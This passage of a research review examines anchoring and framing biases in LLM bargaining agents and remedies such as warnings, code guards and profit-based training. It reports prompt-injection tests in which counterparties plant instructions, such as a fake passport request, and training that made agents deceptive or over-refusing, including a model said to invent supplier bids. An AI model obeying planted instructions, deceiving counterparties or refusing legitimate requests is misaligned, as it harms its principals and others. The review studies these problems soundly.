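If models inherited their biases from people, the biases should at least run in the same direction as people's. Kraishan (2026), in *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, tested seven models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5, on scenarios from the same collection that supplied the anchoring and framing tests for OLMo and T5. All seven showed anchoring in the human direction, with an average score of 0.16, but framing in the opposite direction, with an average of −0.34.

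Kraishan suggests that heavy tuning towards preferred answers may have pushed the models past neutrality, but did not test this. OLMo and T5, which are older and were tuned less, had positive framing scores, which fits the idea. But the study used only five scenarios for each bias, and the conversational models in the outbreak experiments described earlier gambled more under loss wording, as people do. The reversal may therefore be specific to these scenarios rather than a general feature of newer models.

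Models can also have biases that people lack. In *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making*, a 2025 paper by Cheung, Maier and Lieder, most models tended to answer "no" to moral dilemmas, so their advice flipped when the question was reworded. The human participants did not show this tendency. The models also favoured inaction more strongly than people did.

The researchers then compared three versions of Llama 3.1. Dolan (2025) reports in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* that the version tuned as a chatbot showed both biases strongly. The base model and Centaur, a version tuned on data from psychology experiments, did not. So tuning in itself was not the cause, and learning from records of human behaviour did not produce these biases. This is good evidence that chatbot tuning can create a bias, but the experiment did not test anchoring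 or gain and loss framing.

A lean towards "no" may also come from how the answers are presented. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, tested ten newer models and varied the question, the answer words and their printed order separately. The largest biases came almost entirely from the answer word and its position rather than from the model's view of the dilemma. A bargaining agent that must reply "accept" or "reject" could have the same problem, and swapping the labels would be an easy way to check.

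### Clues from bargaining

None of these experiments involved a negotiation, and the bargaining evidence is less direct. Bianchi and colleagues found in 2024 that GPT-4 accepted any positive offer in the one-offer ultimatum game, where a refusal leaves both players with nothing, but not in an equivalent version with three turns. A player who cares only about money should accept in both. GPT-4 may have reproduced the textbook answer from its training text and failed to work it out when the format changed, although the longer game is also harder to analyse.

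People often reject low offers in this game, so if the model was recalling its training text, it had learned what game theorists write about the game rather than how people play it. Training text contains descriptions of ideal behaviour and bargaining advice as well as records of real behaviour, so a model that opens high may be following advice from a negotiation manual.

Changing the language of a negotiation tests the effect of the prompt while keeping the model fixed. *The Language of Bargaining* covers 4,320 games between pairs of older models (GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 Turbo, Claude 3 Haiku and Claude 3.5 Haiku). Agents were instructed to speak and bargain only in Hindi, Gujarati or Punjabi, except in an English baseline with no such instruction. In the ultimatum game, agents accepted 93.1% of proposals in English, 86.7% in Punjabi and 84.4% in Gujarati. The average opening offer was 43.3 out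 of 100 in English and 38.0 in Punjabi. Results were similar when the instruction was written in the language's own script.

One sentence in the prompt can therefore change how a model bargains. But it may do so by making the model draw on different training text, such as Punjabi writing with its own bargaining customs. The models may also be less competent in languages with less training text. The price game is the closest to the sales in most other experiments. In that game, buyers took 64% of the surplus in English and 59% to 60% in the other languages, and the differences were not statistically significant.

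Differences between developers are larger. In Liang and Xu's self-play, the buyer's average share was 30 percentage points higher with Qwen models than with OpenAI's, although all the models had the same prompt. These companies presumably train on much of the same public text, so biases learned from that shared text cannot explain the gap. It could come from their private data, their tuning or how their models respond to that particular prompt.

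The developer is also only a rough guide to how a model splits a deal. Across the three Qwen models, the buyer's share ranged from 53% to 91%, a wider spread than the gap between developers. The averages depend on the setting too. When Liang and Xu allowed only numerical offers, the buyer's share rose from 41.9% to 51.3% with GPT-5-mini, while Google's two stronger models shifted in favour of sellers. Training therefore did not give these models a fixed tendency towards one split.

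### A human-like bias need not be a copied one

Models and people both settle at higher prices after higher opening offers. A model could learn this behaviour from records in which nobody was biased, so the similarity doesn't show that models learned to anchor from anchored people.

Suppose that the buyers and sellers in a set of sales records all know what each item is worth. Every seller asks for 10% more than that, and every buyer pays exactly what the item is worth. No buyer has anchored, yet the asking price predicts the final price perfectly. A model trained on these records would learn to predict the final price by dividing the asking price by 1.1. If it then acted as a buyer and a seller asked $1,100 for an item worth $500, it would expect to pay $1,000. It would make this mistake because its rule works only when sellers ask for 10% more than the item is worth, not because it had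 copied a bias from the buyers in the records.

Testing with random numbers, as Jhang did, does not separate the two explanations. In ordinary text, a number just before a question usually has something to do with the answer, so a model could have learned to use nearby numbers in general, including random ones such as those from a slot machine. So even the anchoring in Llama's base model does not show that it copied a human weakness.

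### An experiment that could settle it

The most decisive test would control the pretraining text itself. Researchers could train small models from scratch on the same general text plus one of three sets of invented sales records:

| Records | Asking price | Buyers |
|---|---|---|
| Informative | Always 10% above the item's worth | Pay what it is worth |
| Uninformative | Random | Pay what it is worth |
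| Anchored | Random | Pay more when the asking price is higher |

Half the items in each set would have a description that reveals their worth. Each model would then act as a buyer against a program that picks its opening price at random. If models only learn which numbers are useful, those trained on informative records should follow the opening price only when the description doesn't reveal the item's worth. If they copy human bias, those trained on anchored records should follow it with either kind of description. Models trained on uninformative records should not follow it at all, unless they have already learned to do so from the general text.

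To test the later stages, researchers could leave some copies of each model untuned, tune others on neutral dialogues, and reward the rest for agreeable answers. They could then run all the copies under several prompts. If models trained on uninformative records start to follow the opening price only after being rewarded for agreeable answers, that tuning is the cause. Each combination would need several runs because the anchoring scores of OLMo and T5 varied so much with the random seed.

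Itzhak and colleagues avoided pretraining from scratch because of its cost, and small models may not behave like the strongest ones. A cheaper test could use OLMo 2, whose developers have released versions from each stage of training. Researchers could give every version the same half-finished negotiation, change only the seller's opening price, and measure the probability each version assigns to each possible counteroffer. This would show when in training the model starts to anchor on the first offer, but not whether the text that caused the anchoring came from biased people.

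## Warnings, longer reasoning and checks outside the model

A firm that deploys another company's model usually cannot retrain it to remove its biases, but it can change the prompt, let the model reason for longer, or have an ordinary program choose or check what the agent sends. These remedies address different weaknesses. For example, a program can reliably stop an agent from going beyond its limit, but it does little to stop the agent from settling just inside that limit.

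### Warning the buyer

Takenami and colleagues told sellers to open high and, in some tests, warned buyers about this in their prompts. The warning explained the anchoring effect and said that the seller would open above its real target. It advised the buyer to keep its own target in mind, make a counteroffer close to it, and ask the seller to justify the price. The warning recovered about a sixth of the buyer's lost utility for GPT-4o, a quarter for GPT-4 Turbo, 30% for Llama 3 and half for Qwen2.5.

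A second experiment kept the same sellers but used two reasoning models as buyers, OpenAI's o1 (December 2024) at its highest reasoning setting and QwQ, which Alibaba built on Qwen2.5. The losses in the table are how much the buyer's utility fell when the seller opened high.

| Buyer | Seller | Utility, ordinary seller | Loss, no warning | Loss, with warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | GPT-4o | −0.04 | 0.38 | 0.32 |
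| o1 | GPT-4o | 0.21 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | Qwen2.5 32B | 0.00 | 0.41 | 0.20 |
| QwQ 32B | Qwen2.5 32B | 0.29 | 0.26 | 0.00 |

Without a warning, o1 lost as much to the anchor as GPT-4o did. It still paid less, but only because it was already the better buyer by 0.25, or about $180 on the flat described earlier. QwQ lost less than Qwen2.5 even without a warning. This second comparison is better evidence that reasoning helps, because QwQ derives from Qwen2.5.

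It is less clear that reasoning models benefit more from warnings. The warning improved o1's results by 0.20 and GPT-4o's by only 0.06, but it improved Qwen2.5's (0.21) nearly as much as QwQ's (0.26).

QwQ's loss of 0.00 also doesn't prove that the anchor stopped working. The advice in the warning would help against any seller, and the experiment didn't test warned buyers against ordinary sellers. If a warned QwQ would have scored 0.55 against an ordinary seller, the high opening still lowered its score by 0.25, and tougher bargaining offset the loss. The principal gets the same price either way, but a buyer that is tougher with everyone may lose deals with honest sellers. The experiment could not measure those lost deals because its design kept failed negotiations rare.

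These results are compatible with the correlation of 0.91 that Ríos and colleagues found between first and final prices in Gemini 2.5 Pro, another reasoning model. Gemini could still lose less to a deliberate anchor than a model without reasoning, because a correlation measures how closely final prices follow opening prices, whereas Takenami and colleagues measured how much a higher opening costs. If a seller opens at 50, 60 and 70 in three games and the buyer pays 45, 46 and 47, the correlation is 1, but each extra 10 in the opening costs the buyer only 1. Gemini's correlation also partly reflects differences in the limits between games, and nobody compared it with a version of Gemini that does not reason.

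Having the same model reason for longer may have little effect on the deals it reaches. Liang and Xu ran GPT-5.2 at low, medium and high reasoning effort in their supply-contract negotiations. Higher effort shortened the bargaining but had no significant effect on the deal rate, the joint profit or the split. Copies of the same model played both sides, though, so any advantage from thinking longer could have cancelled out in the split.

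### A formula for a good deal

Oh and colleagues give a buyer what they call utility feedback. The agent doesn't learn its true score during the negotiation. Instead, its prompt contains a formula for scoring possible deals, and it has to guess the one number it lacks, the seller's cost. For a single product, the score is approximately

1.01 × (budget − price)/(budget − cost) + 0.88 × (opening price − price)/(opening price − cost) + 1.10

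The final 1.10 is for getting the product the buyer wanted, and it shrinks if the buyer settles for a substitute. The researchers chose the weights by asking people which of two negotiations was better for the buyer.

Suppose a buyer has a budget of $500, the seller opens at $550, and the buyer guesses that the seller's cost is $400. A price of $450 scores 0.51 + 0.59 + 1.10 = 2.20. If the buyer lowers its guess to $350, the same price scores only 1.88, so the buyer has more reason to keep bargaining. The prompt includes an instruction for the buyer to guess as low as is realistic.

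The table shows the average profit of three buyers across nine products, with DeepSeek-v3.2 as the seller. A failed negotiation counts as zero profit.

| Buyer | Ordinary prompt | With the formula | Offers set by a program | Deal rate, offers set by a program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | $22.50 | $30.70 | $25.10 | 50% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | $14.40 | $24.10 | $6.30 | 12% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | $6.10 | $19.60 | $40.60 | 67% |

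The formula raised profit for all three buyers, and they still reached a deal at least 99% of the time. The exact formula may not matter much, because Oh and colleagues got a similar gain for GPT-4o with a prompt that asked the buyer to estimate the seller's cost, judge how flexible the seller was and predict the effect of its next offer. That prompt raised GPT-4o's average score from 1.12 to 1.64, compared with 1.61 for the formula. The gain probably comes from thinking about the seller's position instead of accepting the first tolerable price.

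An estimate of the seller's cost could also weaken an anchor by giving the buyer another number to bargain from. But the formula also rewards the buyer for bringing the price down from the seller's opening, so a seller can make the same price look better by starting higher. In the example above, the deal at $450 would score 2.35 instead of 2.20 if the seller had opened at $700 instead of $550. The researchers varied the opening price only with ordinary prompts, so it is unknown whether the formula makes buyers more or less susceptible to anchoring. Removing the term that contains the opening price would be a sensible precaution.

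### Letting a program choose the offers

The last two columns of the table come from OG-Narrator, a method that Xia and colleagues introduced in 2024. A program raises the buyer's offers steadily from 50% to 100% of the buyer's budget, and the model writes the messages. The offers do not depend on the seller's price, so a high opening price cannot raise them.

With Claude Sonnet 4.5, this earned more than six times as much as the ordinary prompt, although a third of the negotiations failed. With DeepSeek-v3.2 as the buyer, nearly all failed. Oh and colleagues blame the rigid schedule, which led sellers to quit before the offers became acceptable. Anyone who knows the schedule's rule can also work out the buyer's budget, since a first bid of $250 means a budget of $500.

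A program could hide the limit better by choosing its opening offer at random. *Mitigating Anchoring Bias in LLM-Based Agents for Energy-Efficient 6G Autonomous Networks* (Chergui, Carballo González and colleagues, 2026) uses random openings to reduce anchoring bias instead. In its simulation, two agents have up to five rounds to agree on how to divide 60 MHz of radio bandwidth and some computing capacity between two kinds of mobile traffic, one of which must arrive almost instantly. Both agents run on a model with only one billion parameters.

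The anchor in this setting is the agent's own first request. An agent normally opens near the amount of bandwidth it needs according to a simulation of its traffic, then stays too close to that figure and wastes energy on spare capacity. Under the new method, a program draws the first request from a truncated Weibull distribution, a lopsided bell curve with its ends cut off, and tells the model to open with it. If ordinary traffic needs 42 MHz, the draw falls between 24 and 44 MHz, and the most likely value is 36 MHz. The method produced energy savings of up to 25% in a test of 200 trials.

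It is unclear how much of this improvement came from randomness, because the method also makes agents ask for less. In the example, the average draw is about 35.5 MHz, well below the usual request of about 42. Smaller requests help in themselves, because two large ones can exceed the total capacity and force both sides into hasty concessions. A fixed request of 35.5 MHz would be the obvious comparison, but the researchers compared the method only with the usual higher request.

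The method probably doesn't transfer well to adversarial bargaining, because neither network agent was trying to exploit the other. *A Tutorial on Cognitive Biases in Agentic AI-Driven 6G Autonomous Networks* (2025) describes an earlier version of the problem, in which the agents seek a joint agreement that is good enough for both. In a price negotiation, the harmful anchor comes from the counterparty, and an agent cannot randomise the counterparty's offer.

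Random openings could still help an agent whose habits are easy to learn, such as a seller that always opens at 50. Like the random noise that Rani added to bids, they would make the agent's behaviour harder to predict, but they can cost money. If each extra dollar in the opening adds 40 cents to the final price, a seller that randomly opens $50 lower loses $20. A seller facing a new counterparty would do better to always open at the highest price it can justify.

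### Blocking bad deals

Liang and Xu told every agent to reject contracts with a negative expected profit, but some agents accepted them anyway. The table shows how often a deal left one side with a negative expected profit when copies of the same model negotiated.

| Tier | Models | Loss-making deals |
|---|---|---|
| Flagship | GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3-Max | 0.0% |
| Middle | GPT-5-mini, Gemini 3 Flash, Qwen3-32B | 0.6% |
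| Baseline | GPT-4o-mini, Qwen2.5-14B, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 19.2% |

GPT-4o-mini (36.2%) and Qwen2.5-14B (20.0%) caused most of the baseline losses. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which reasons, had a rate of 2.9%. GPT-4o-mini and Qwen2.5-14B were the only models in the study that do not reason, but they were also the oldest, so reasoning may not fully explain the difference.

Buyers made 109 of the 138 errors, probably because their calculation is harder. A seller only has to check that the payment covers $30 for each unit, while a buyer has to allow for units it may not sell. Paying $2,700 for 60 units looks profitable at a retail price of $60 each, but a buyer with low demand expects to resell only about 40 of them and so loses about $300.

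A short program can do this calculation before every acceptance, and Liang and Xu consider such a check essential for weak models. They suggest lighter monitoring for strong ones, but the check is so easy to run that there is little reason to leave it out. Even flagship models from different companies made 3 loss-making deals in 1,440 negotiations, all with Qwen3-Max as the seller. A profitable contract was always available in these experiments, but not in the tournament that Bergemann and colleagues ran, where some models sold to o3 below their own limits.

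This kind of check does not remove anchoring. If the buyer of the flat had a limit of $2,500, a high opening offer could still raise the price from $2,150 to $2,450 without triggering the check.

### Checking actions is easier than checking words

Liu tested a similar check, called a code guard, on Qwen3.5-9B in SovereignNegotiation-Bench. The guard covers binding steps, such as accepting an offer or sharing a document that needs approval. Liu compared it with two prompts. One was a checklist that made the agent consider its duties to the principal before each action. The other, from PrincipalBench, described the counterparty as an adversarial stranger and told the agent to keep its offers strictly inside the limit and to refuse requests for private information without saying what it was withholding.

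| Version | Faithful success | Deal rate | Deal worse than the limit | Step without required approval | Private information revealed | Planted instruction followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original prompt | 30% | 59% | 4% | 12% | 54% | 57% |
| Checklist | 30% | 55% | 3% | 8% | 49% | 20% |
| PrincipalBench prompt | 23% | 26% | 3% | 3% | 35% | 10% |
| Code guard | 33% | 54% | 0% | 2% | 57% | 35% |

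The last column covers negotiations in which the counterparty's message contained an instruction aimed at the agent, such as a fake compliance check asking for a passport number. Both prompts made the agent much less likely to obey, reducing the rate to 20% and 10%. These rates are noisy, since the original prompt gave 46% and 47% in two repeat runs, but the reductions are much larger than that variation.

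The guard eliminated deals beyond the limit but did not make the agent less likely to reveal that limit, because it does not check the messages. In the hospital negotiation described earlier, Ethan's agent could offer $2,500 and add that Ethan cannot pay more than $3,600. The offer is within the agent's authority, so the guard allows it, and the hospital then holds out for $3,600.

The PrincipalBench prompt reduced every kind of breach, but it cut the deal rate from 59% to 26%. The average score for the terms fell from 0.13 to 0.04 out of 1. The prompt also significantly reduced faithful success, which no other remedy changed significantly. The agent apparently kept more secrets partly by negotiating less effectively. These tests used one small model without reasoning, so a stronger model might follow the same prompt with fewer lost deals.

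A program could also search outgoing messages for the limit, but it would miss hints such as "pretty motivated". It might be safer to keep the real limit from the agent. Ethan's agent could know only that it may accept $2,650 or less and must ask about anything higher, while a separate program holds the real limit of $3,600 and approves or refuses each request. The agent could then reveal only the lower number. Liu's benchmark already has a channel for asking the principal, so this would be easy to test. In the published experiments, however, the agent always knew the limit.

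### Numbers without words

A more drastic remedy is to ban conversation. Liang and Xu repeated their 2,160 self-play negotiations with agents that could only send numerical offers, accept or reject. The deal rate fell from 98.9% to 96.4%, and the share of the possible joint profit that the agents achieved fell from 95.4% to 92.8%. That share fell only from 98.9% to 98.3% for flagship models, but from 91.0% to 87.7% for baseline models.

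Banning messages blocks pleas of desperation, false deadlines, planted instructions and stated limits. It doesn't stop anchoring, because the first offer is still a number. A series of offers can also still reveal a negotiator's limit. Nor does the ban make the split neutral. Differences between developers persisted, and the buyer's share changed detectably for four of the nine models, though not all in the same direction, as described earlier. A firm that bans messages therefore needs to test its own model again.

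A ban on words also removes legitimate arguments. Ethan's agent can lower the hospital bill by pointing out a duplicated charge, which it could not do if it could send only numbers. A platform could keep that benefit by letting agents attach documents from a fixed list while still blocking free text.

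## Training negotiators against these biases, and its side effects

Prompts and outside checks don't change the model. A developer that controls the model could train it to bargain better, which might remove some of the habits that counterparties exploit. Published attempts mostly use small open models, and they reward profit or loyalty to the principal rather than resistance to anchoring or framing.

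### Imitation and reward

Training usually has two stages. In the first, supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example negotiations. For every turn in a transcript, it sees the instructions and the conversation so far and learns to produce the next turn. This can teach it to open high or to walk away, but it also copies any mistakes in the transcripts.

In reinforcement learning, the model negotiates for itself and training makes whatever earned a high reward more likely. A common method is group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The model attempts the same negotiation several times, with the same item and limits, and each attempt gets a score called its advantage:

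advantage = (reward − group's average reward) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose a buyer makes four attempts at a negotiation, and its reward is its share of the surplus, or zero if there is no deal. In one attempt, the seller never goes below the buyer's limit, so the buyer sensibly walks away. In another, the buyer walks away even though the seller has offered an acceptable price. The other two end in deals. The rewards average 0.2, with a standard deviation of about 0.245.

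| Attempt | Reward | Reward minus average | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensible refusal | 0 | −0.2 | −0.8 |
| Careless refusal | 0 | −0.2 | −0.8 |
| Poor deal | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Good deal | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.6 |

Training then makes everything the model wrote in the good deal more likely and everything it wrote in the two refusals less likely. It discourages both refusals equally because the reward depends only on the result. Every word in an attempt gets the same advantage, so a good opening offer becomes less likely if the negotiation later fails for some other reason.

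The method keeps each update small by giving no further credit once a word's probability has changed by a set fraction, often 20%. If the model chose a word with probability 0.30 and reached a good deal, the update rewards raising that probability only up to 0.36. A separate penalty discourages the model from drifting far from its version at the start of this stage.

### Learning to hold out, then to close

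Bergemann and colleagues put two Qwen3 models, with 8 and 14 billion parameters, through both stages. DeepSeek-R1 first bargained with itself in their price simulator, and the Qwen models learned from a filtered set of its transcripts. They then bargained against GPT-4.1, as buyer or seller at random, in groups of eight attempts. The reward was

0.5 × valid format + 0.5 × working commands + 0.5 × consistency + surplus share

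Each part ranges from 0 to 1. The consistency score falls if, for example, the agent accepts a worse offer than one it has already rejected. An agent that gets the first three parts right earns 1.5 for walking away and 1.7 for a deal that captures 20% of the surplus. It also earns 1.5 for a loss-making deal, so it gets the same reward for that mistake as for a sensible refusal.

The researchers tested every version against GPT-4.1 and against OpenAI's o3-mini, which was not used in training. Each row of the table covers 400 scenarios in which a deal was possible. "RL" is the version after both stages.

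| Model and role | Opponent | Deal rate, untrained | After imitation | After RL | Surplus share, untrained | After imitation | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B buyer | GPT-4.1 | 70% | 86% | 70% | 22% | 41% | 20% |
| 8B buyer | o3-mini | 67% | 79% | 70% | 11% | 36% | 12% |
| 8B seller | GPT-4.1 | 80% | 70% | 78% | 33% | 61% | 32% |
| 8B seller | o3-mini | 70% | 57% | 69% | 25% | 65% | 26% |
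| 14B buyer | GPT-4.1 | 97% | 72% | 96% | 23% | 45% | 22% |
| 14B buyer | o3-mini | 95% | 64% | 94% | 13% | 37% | 13% |
| 14B seller | GPT-4.1 | 97% | 49% | 99% | 39% | 58% | 40% |
| 14B seller | o3-mini | 95% | 41% | 96% | 33% | 61% | 38% |

Imitation roughly doubled the surplus share in most rows but lowered the deal rate in six of the eight. The 8B buyer was the exception, perhaps because it bargained so poorly at first that imitation mainly taught it to negotiate coherently.

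Counting a failed negotiation as zero gives a better idea of what the principal gained. On that measure, training raised the 8B buyer's average share against o3-mini from about 7% to 29%. But the 14B seller lost so many deals after training that its average fell from 38% to 29% against GPT-4.1 and from 31% to 25% against o3-mini.

Reinforcement learning then undid nearly all of the change, leaving most results within a few points of those of the untrained models. Bergemann and colleagues attribute this to the reward, because closing a deal can earn extra reward while walking away never does. This explains why the deal rates recovered, but not why the 8B model got worse at earning the reward. Its average share across the two roles against GPT-4.1, its training opponent, fell from about 39% after imitation to about 20%, counting failures as zero. The 14B model's share stayed at about 30%.

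The format and consistency scores, which make up 60% of the maximum reward, may have outweighed the surplus. The 8B model may also have lost what it learned from imitation before learning anything better. Successful negotiations were rare in the first 20 training steps, and the rate of loss-making deals started above 30%, although the imitation-trained models made such deals in at most 1.25% of these tests. The result is therefore weak evidence that reinforcement learning in general makes negotiators too eager to close deals.

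Loss-making deals followed a similar pattern in scenarios where no price suited both sides. Against o3-mini, the 8B seller sold below its limit 4% of the time before training, 0.25% after imitation and 6.5% after reinforcement learning. The 14B seller did so at most 0.25% of the time at every stage. Bergemann and colleagues suggest penalising these deals explicitly. A penalty would make walking away score better than a loss, but it wouldn't distinguish sensible refusals from careless ones when a deal was possible.

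### More profit and fewer deals

Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, with its reasoning turned off, in the kind of simultaneous-offer game where informed agents had done worse than uninformed ones. The reward was the model's share of the surplus, which already penalised losses because it is negative for a loss-making deal and zero for no deal. They compared GRPO with CISPO, a variant that limits updates differently, and used 16 attempts per group.

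One set of runs trained only the buyer or only the seller. The trained model was given both sides' price limits, while its opponent, an untrained copy, was given only its own. Trained buyers lowered the average price by about 45% of the surplus with both GRPO and CISPO. Trained sellers raised it by 35% of the surplus with GRPO and 47% with CISPO.

The seller trained with CISPO pushed the average price above the buyer's limit. The untrained buyer's average share of the surplus fell from 63% against an untrained seller to −3% against the trained one. Training reversed the seller's disadvantage from knowing the buyer's limit, but much of this seems to come from tougher demands rather than better use of information, because trained sellers also got much higher prices when they did not know the limit.

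Those demands also caused more negotiations to fail. When the sellers knew the buyer's limit, their deal rate fell by 13 percentage points after GRPO and 28 after CISPO. When neither side knew the other's limit, prices in completed deals rose by almost half the surplus, but the sellers' average profit fell by 10% of the surplus with GRPO and 28% with CISPO, presumably because so many negotiations failed.

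In another set of runs, one model trained against itself, playing both buyer and seller. A deal always creates the full surplus, but each role earned a reward only for its own share. A seller that asked for more therefore gained whenever the buyer gave in, even if other buyers refused. The resulting deals usually favoured the seller. When neither side knew the other's limit, the two sides together lost about 8% of the possible surplus compared with untrained copies. The loss reached 14% when the jointly trained model sold to an untrained buyer.

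Deadlock is therefore an observed side effect of training. It appeared after imitation training in the Qwen3 price negotiations. It also appeared here after reinforcement learning, even though a failed negotiation earned no reward.

### Deception

A judge model, GPT-5.2, rated the agents' honesty from 0 (outright lies about their limit) to 4 (complete openness), with 2 for withholding information without misleading anyone. It rated credulity from 0 (complete distrust) to 4 (complete trust). Miceli-Barone and colleagues report these scores mainly as changes from the untrained model. The table gives the changes when neither side knew the other's limit.

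| Who trained | Agent rated | Method | Change in honesty | Change in credulity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer only | Buyer | GRPO | −0.22 | +0.11 |
| Buyer only | Buyer | CISPO | −0.20 | +0.12 |
| Seller only | Seller | GRPO | −0.74 | −0.40 |
| Seller only | Seller | CISPO | −0.85 | −0.65 |
| Both together | Seller | GRPO | −0.24 | Not significant |
| Both together | Seller | CISPO | −0.43 | Not significant |
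| Both together | Buyer | GRPO | Not significant | +0.15 |
| Both together | Buyer | CISPO | −0.12 | +0.16 |

The five untrained models in the earlier grocery experiment scored between 0.96 and 1.81 for honesty in this condition, so models mislead each other even without training for profit. Training sellers alone made them much less honest and less trusting. Buyers became more trusting, which might help a dishonest seller, but the change was small (0.1 or 0.2 on this scale).

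In a published example about a bag of salt, the seller's honesty score fell from 2 to 0 after joint training with CISPO, and the buyer's fell from 2 to 1. But their opening messages hardly changed, and the seller spoke of a fair price both before and after training. The main difference was that the trained seller opened at $7.00 instead of $5.50. The buyer's limit was $6.17, but they settled at $6.50, a loss for the buyer.

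The trained models' honesty scores may therefore have fallen partly because the models used the same pleasantries while making tougher demands. The judge also gave untrained sellers slightly lower honesty scores when they faced a buyer trained with CISPO, although the sellers hadn't changed. The ratings are decent evidence that the trained models became more misleading, but weaker evidence that they learned to tell new lies.

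The researchers had replaced each attempt's reward with its rank in the group before calculating advantages. When they used the original rewards with CISPO instead, the informed buyer's honesty fell by 0.18 rather than 0.36, while its surplus share still rose by 33 points, compared with 37 before. Training for profit may not have to reduce honesty as much as the first results suggest.

Claude Opus 4.7, a leading commercial model, seems to have developed a similar problem. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, training Opus 4.7 in business skills and in resisting adversarial agents inadvertently contributed to dishonesty. Anthropic removed that training for Opus 4.8. Opus 4.8 did not show the same misconduct in Vending-Bench 2, a simulated year of running a vending machine business, but it was easier to scam and negotiated worse deals.

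Both models started the simulation with $500. At maximum reasoning effort, Opus 4.7 finished with $10,937 and Opus 4.8 with $2,992. At high effort, they finished with $7,971 and $5,787. Andon Labs, which runs the benchmark, suggests in *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* that Opus 4.8 reasoned so much at maximum effort that it had to condense its records more often and forgot more. The smaller gap at high effort is therefore probably a better guide to the effect of the removed training, though the models also differ in other ways.

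Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) calls Claude Fable 5 a step back towards the earlier, deceptive models. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports that Opus 5 set a record on the benchmark while inventing supplier bids and breaking truces. Tests of finished models cannot show which part of training caused this behaviour. Combined with the grocery experiments and Anthropic's own diagnosis, they are still enough to count deception as an observed side effect of training for commercial success.

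### Keeping secrets without refusing everything

Training can also target disclosure. *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?*, which introduced PrincipalBench, used distillation, in which a small "student" model learns from a larger "teacher". The teacher was Qwen3-32B with a prompt about protecting its principal, and the student was an already fine-tuned Qwen3-8B. The student wrote its own replies, and at each word the researchers compared the two models' probabilities for what should come next. Training reduced this measure of disagreement:

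sum over possible words of teacher's probability × ln(teacher's probability / student's probability)

Suppose a negotiator can either refuse to state its limit or reveal it. The teacher gives these options probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the student gives each 0.5. The disagreement is 0.9 × ln 1.8 + 0.1 × ln 0.2, or about 0.37. If the student moves to 0.8 and 0.2, the disagreement falls to about 0.04. Comparing the student with the teacher in this way gives feedback on every word, whereas GRPO gives one score for a whole negotiation.

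After one round of distillation, the student failed 39.2 of 108 tests on average, down from 47.8. But when a different judge model scored the tests, failures fell only from 42.6 to 41.4, which could easily be chance. A program that searched for leaked facts also found no significant improvement, so the evidence that distillation helped is weak.

The researchers then repeated the process from each new version of the student, and did the same with a Llama 3.1 student and a larger Llama teacher. The table gives the number of tests, out of 108, in which the student leaked a fact or refused a legitimate request.

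| Round | Qwen, leaked | Qwen, refused | Llama, leaked | Llama, refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13 | 32 | 3 | 25 |
| 2 | 9 | 35 | 9 | 20 |
| 3 | 15 | 40 | 7 | 15 |
| 4 | 17 | 42 | 6 | 17 |
| 5 | 19 | 32 | – | – |

The paper argues that leaking and refusing too much are structurally linked, so that reducing one increases the other. Some results fit this, such as the second rounds for Qwen and Llama, but in the third round Llama improved on both measures and Qwen got worse on both. These are single runs with small counts, so they can't show whether the tradeoff is unavoidable.

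Other attempts to avoid the trade-off also failed. Reinforcement learning starting from the first distilled Qwen student increased total failures from 33 to 46, mostly through more refusals. Using about four times as much distillation data raised the failure rate on new cases from 40% to 56%. Over-refusal has thus been observed in trained agents, and it could deadlock a negotiation even when the agent's price demands are reasonable.

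### Meeting new opponents

An agent may learn to beat its training partner instead of learning to bargain. In the Qwen3 price negotiations, however, imitation raised the surplus share more against o3-mini than against GPT-4.1, for both models in both roles.

Neither opponent had supplied the transcripts, so both were new to the models at that stage. Imitation helped most where the untrained models were weakest. Among the cheapest fifth of products, the 8B buyer's surplus share against o3-mini rose from 1.8% to 31.5%. This suggests it had learned to scale its offers to an item's value rather than memorising prices. However, some test products may not have been new to the models, because each test had 800 scenarios and the researchers had set aside only about 270 products for testing.

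Reinforcement learning used GPT-4.1 as the only opponent and produced few gains that could carry over to other opponents. Its side effects may have been worse against a model it hadn't trained with. When no deal could profit both sides, the 8B seller made 26 loss-making deals in 400 scenarios with o3-mini and 16 with GPT-4.1, though that difference could be due to chance.

PrincipalBench offers more direct evidence that a trained negotiator's behavior depends on its opponent. The distilled Qwen student failed 33 tests against Claude Sonnet, 38 against GPT-5 and 49 against Gemini 3 Flash. Its leaks against the same opponents numbered 13, 14 and 20. This dependence has been observed for loyalty and secrecy but is still conjecture for prices. The grocery sellers are an obvious case to test, since they trained against a buyer that would pay more than its limit. A buyer with a simple program checking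 its limit would refuse those deals, and the sellers' tactics might then earn very little.

### Training against the bias itself

No published study appears to have trained a bargaining model specifically to resist anchoring or framing, or to have measured its susceptibility before and after training. A higher surplus share would not show that a model had become less susceptible, because a trained buyer could start with lower bids and pay less overall, yet still pay 40 cents more for every extra dollar in the seller's opening price.

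Studies outside bargaining give some reason for caution. *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data* compared several remedies on single questions and found that none eliminated anchoring, though reasoning helped most. *CogBias* (2026) tested instructions rather than training. Averaged over three models, the instructions raised accuracy on framing problems from 17.7% to 24.3%, but lowered it from 42.8% to 21.8% on problems about hyperbolic discounting, the tendency to overvalue immediate rewards. If training had the same effect, an agent trained to resist loss wording might become worse at deciding whether to wait for a better price.

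A direct method would be to have a program choose the seller's opening price at random and to reward the buyer for its share of the surplus. The opening would reveal nothing about the seller's limit, so the buyer would earn most by learning to ignore it. But the buyer might also learn to ignore openings that do carry information.

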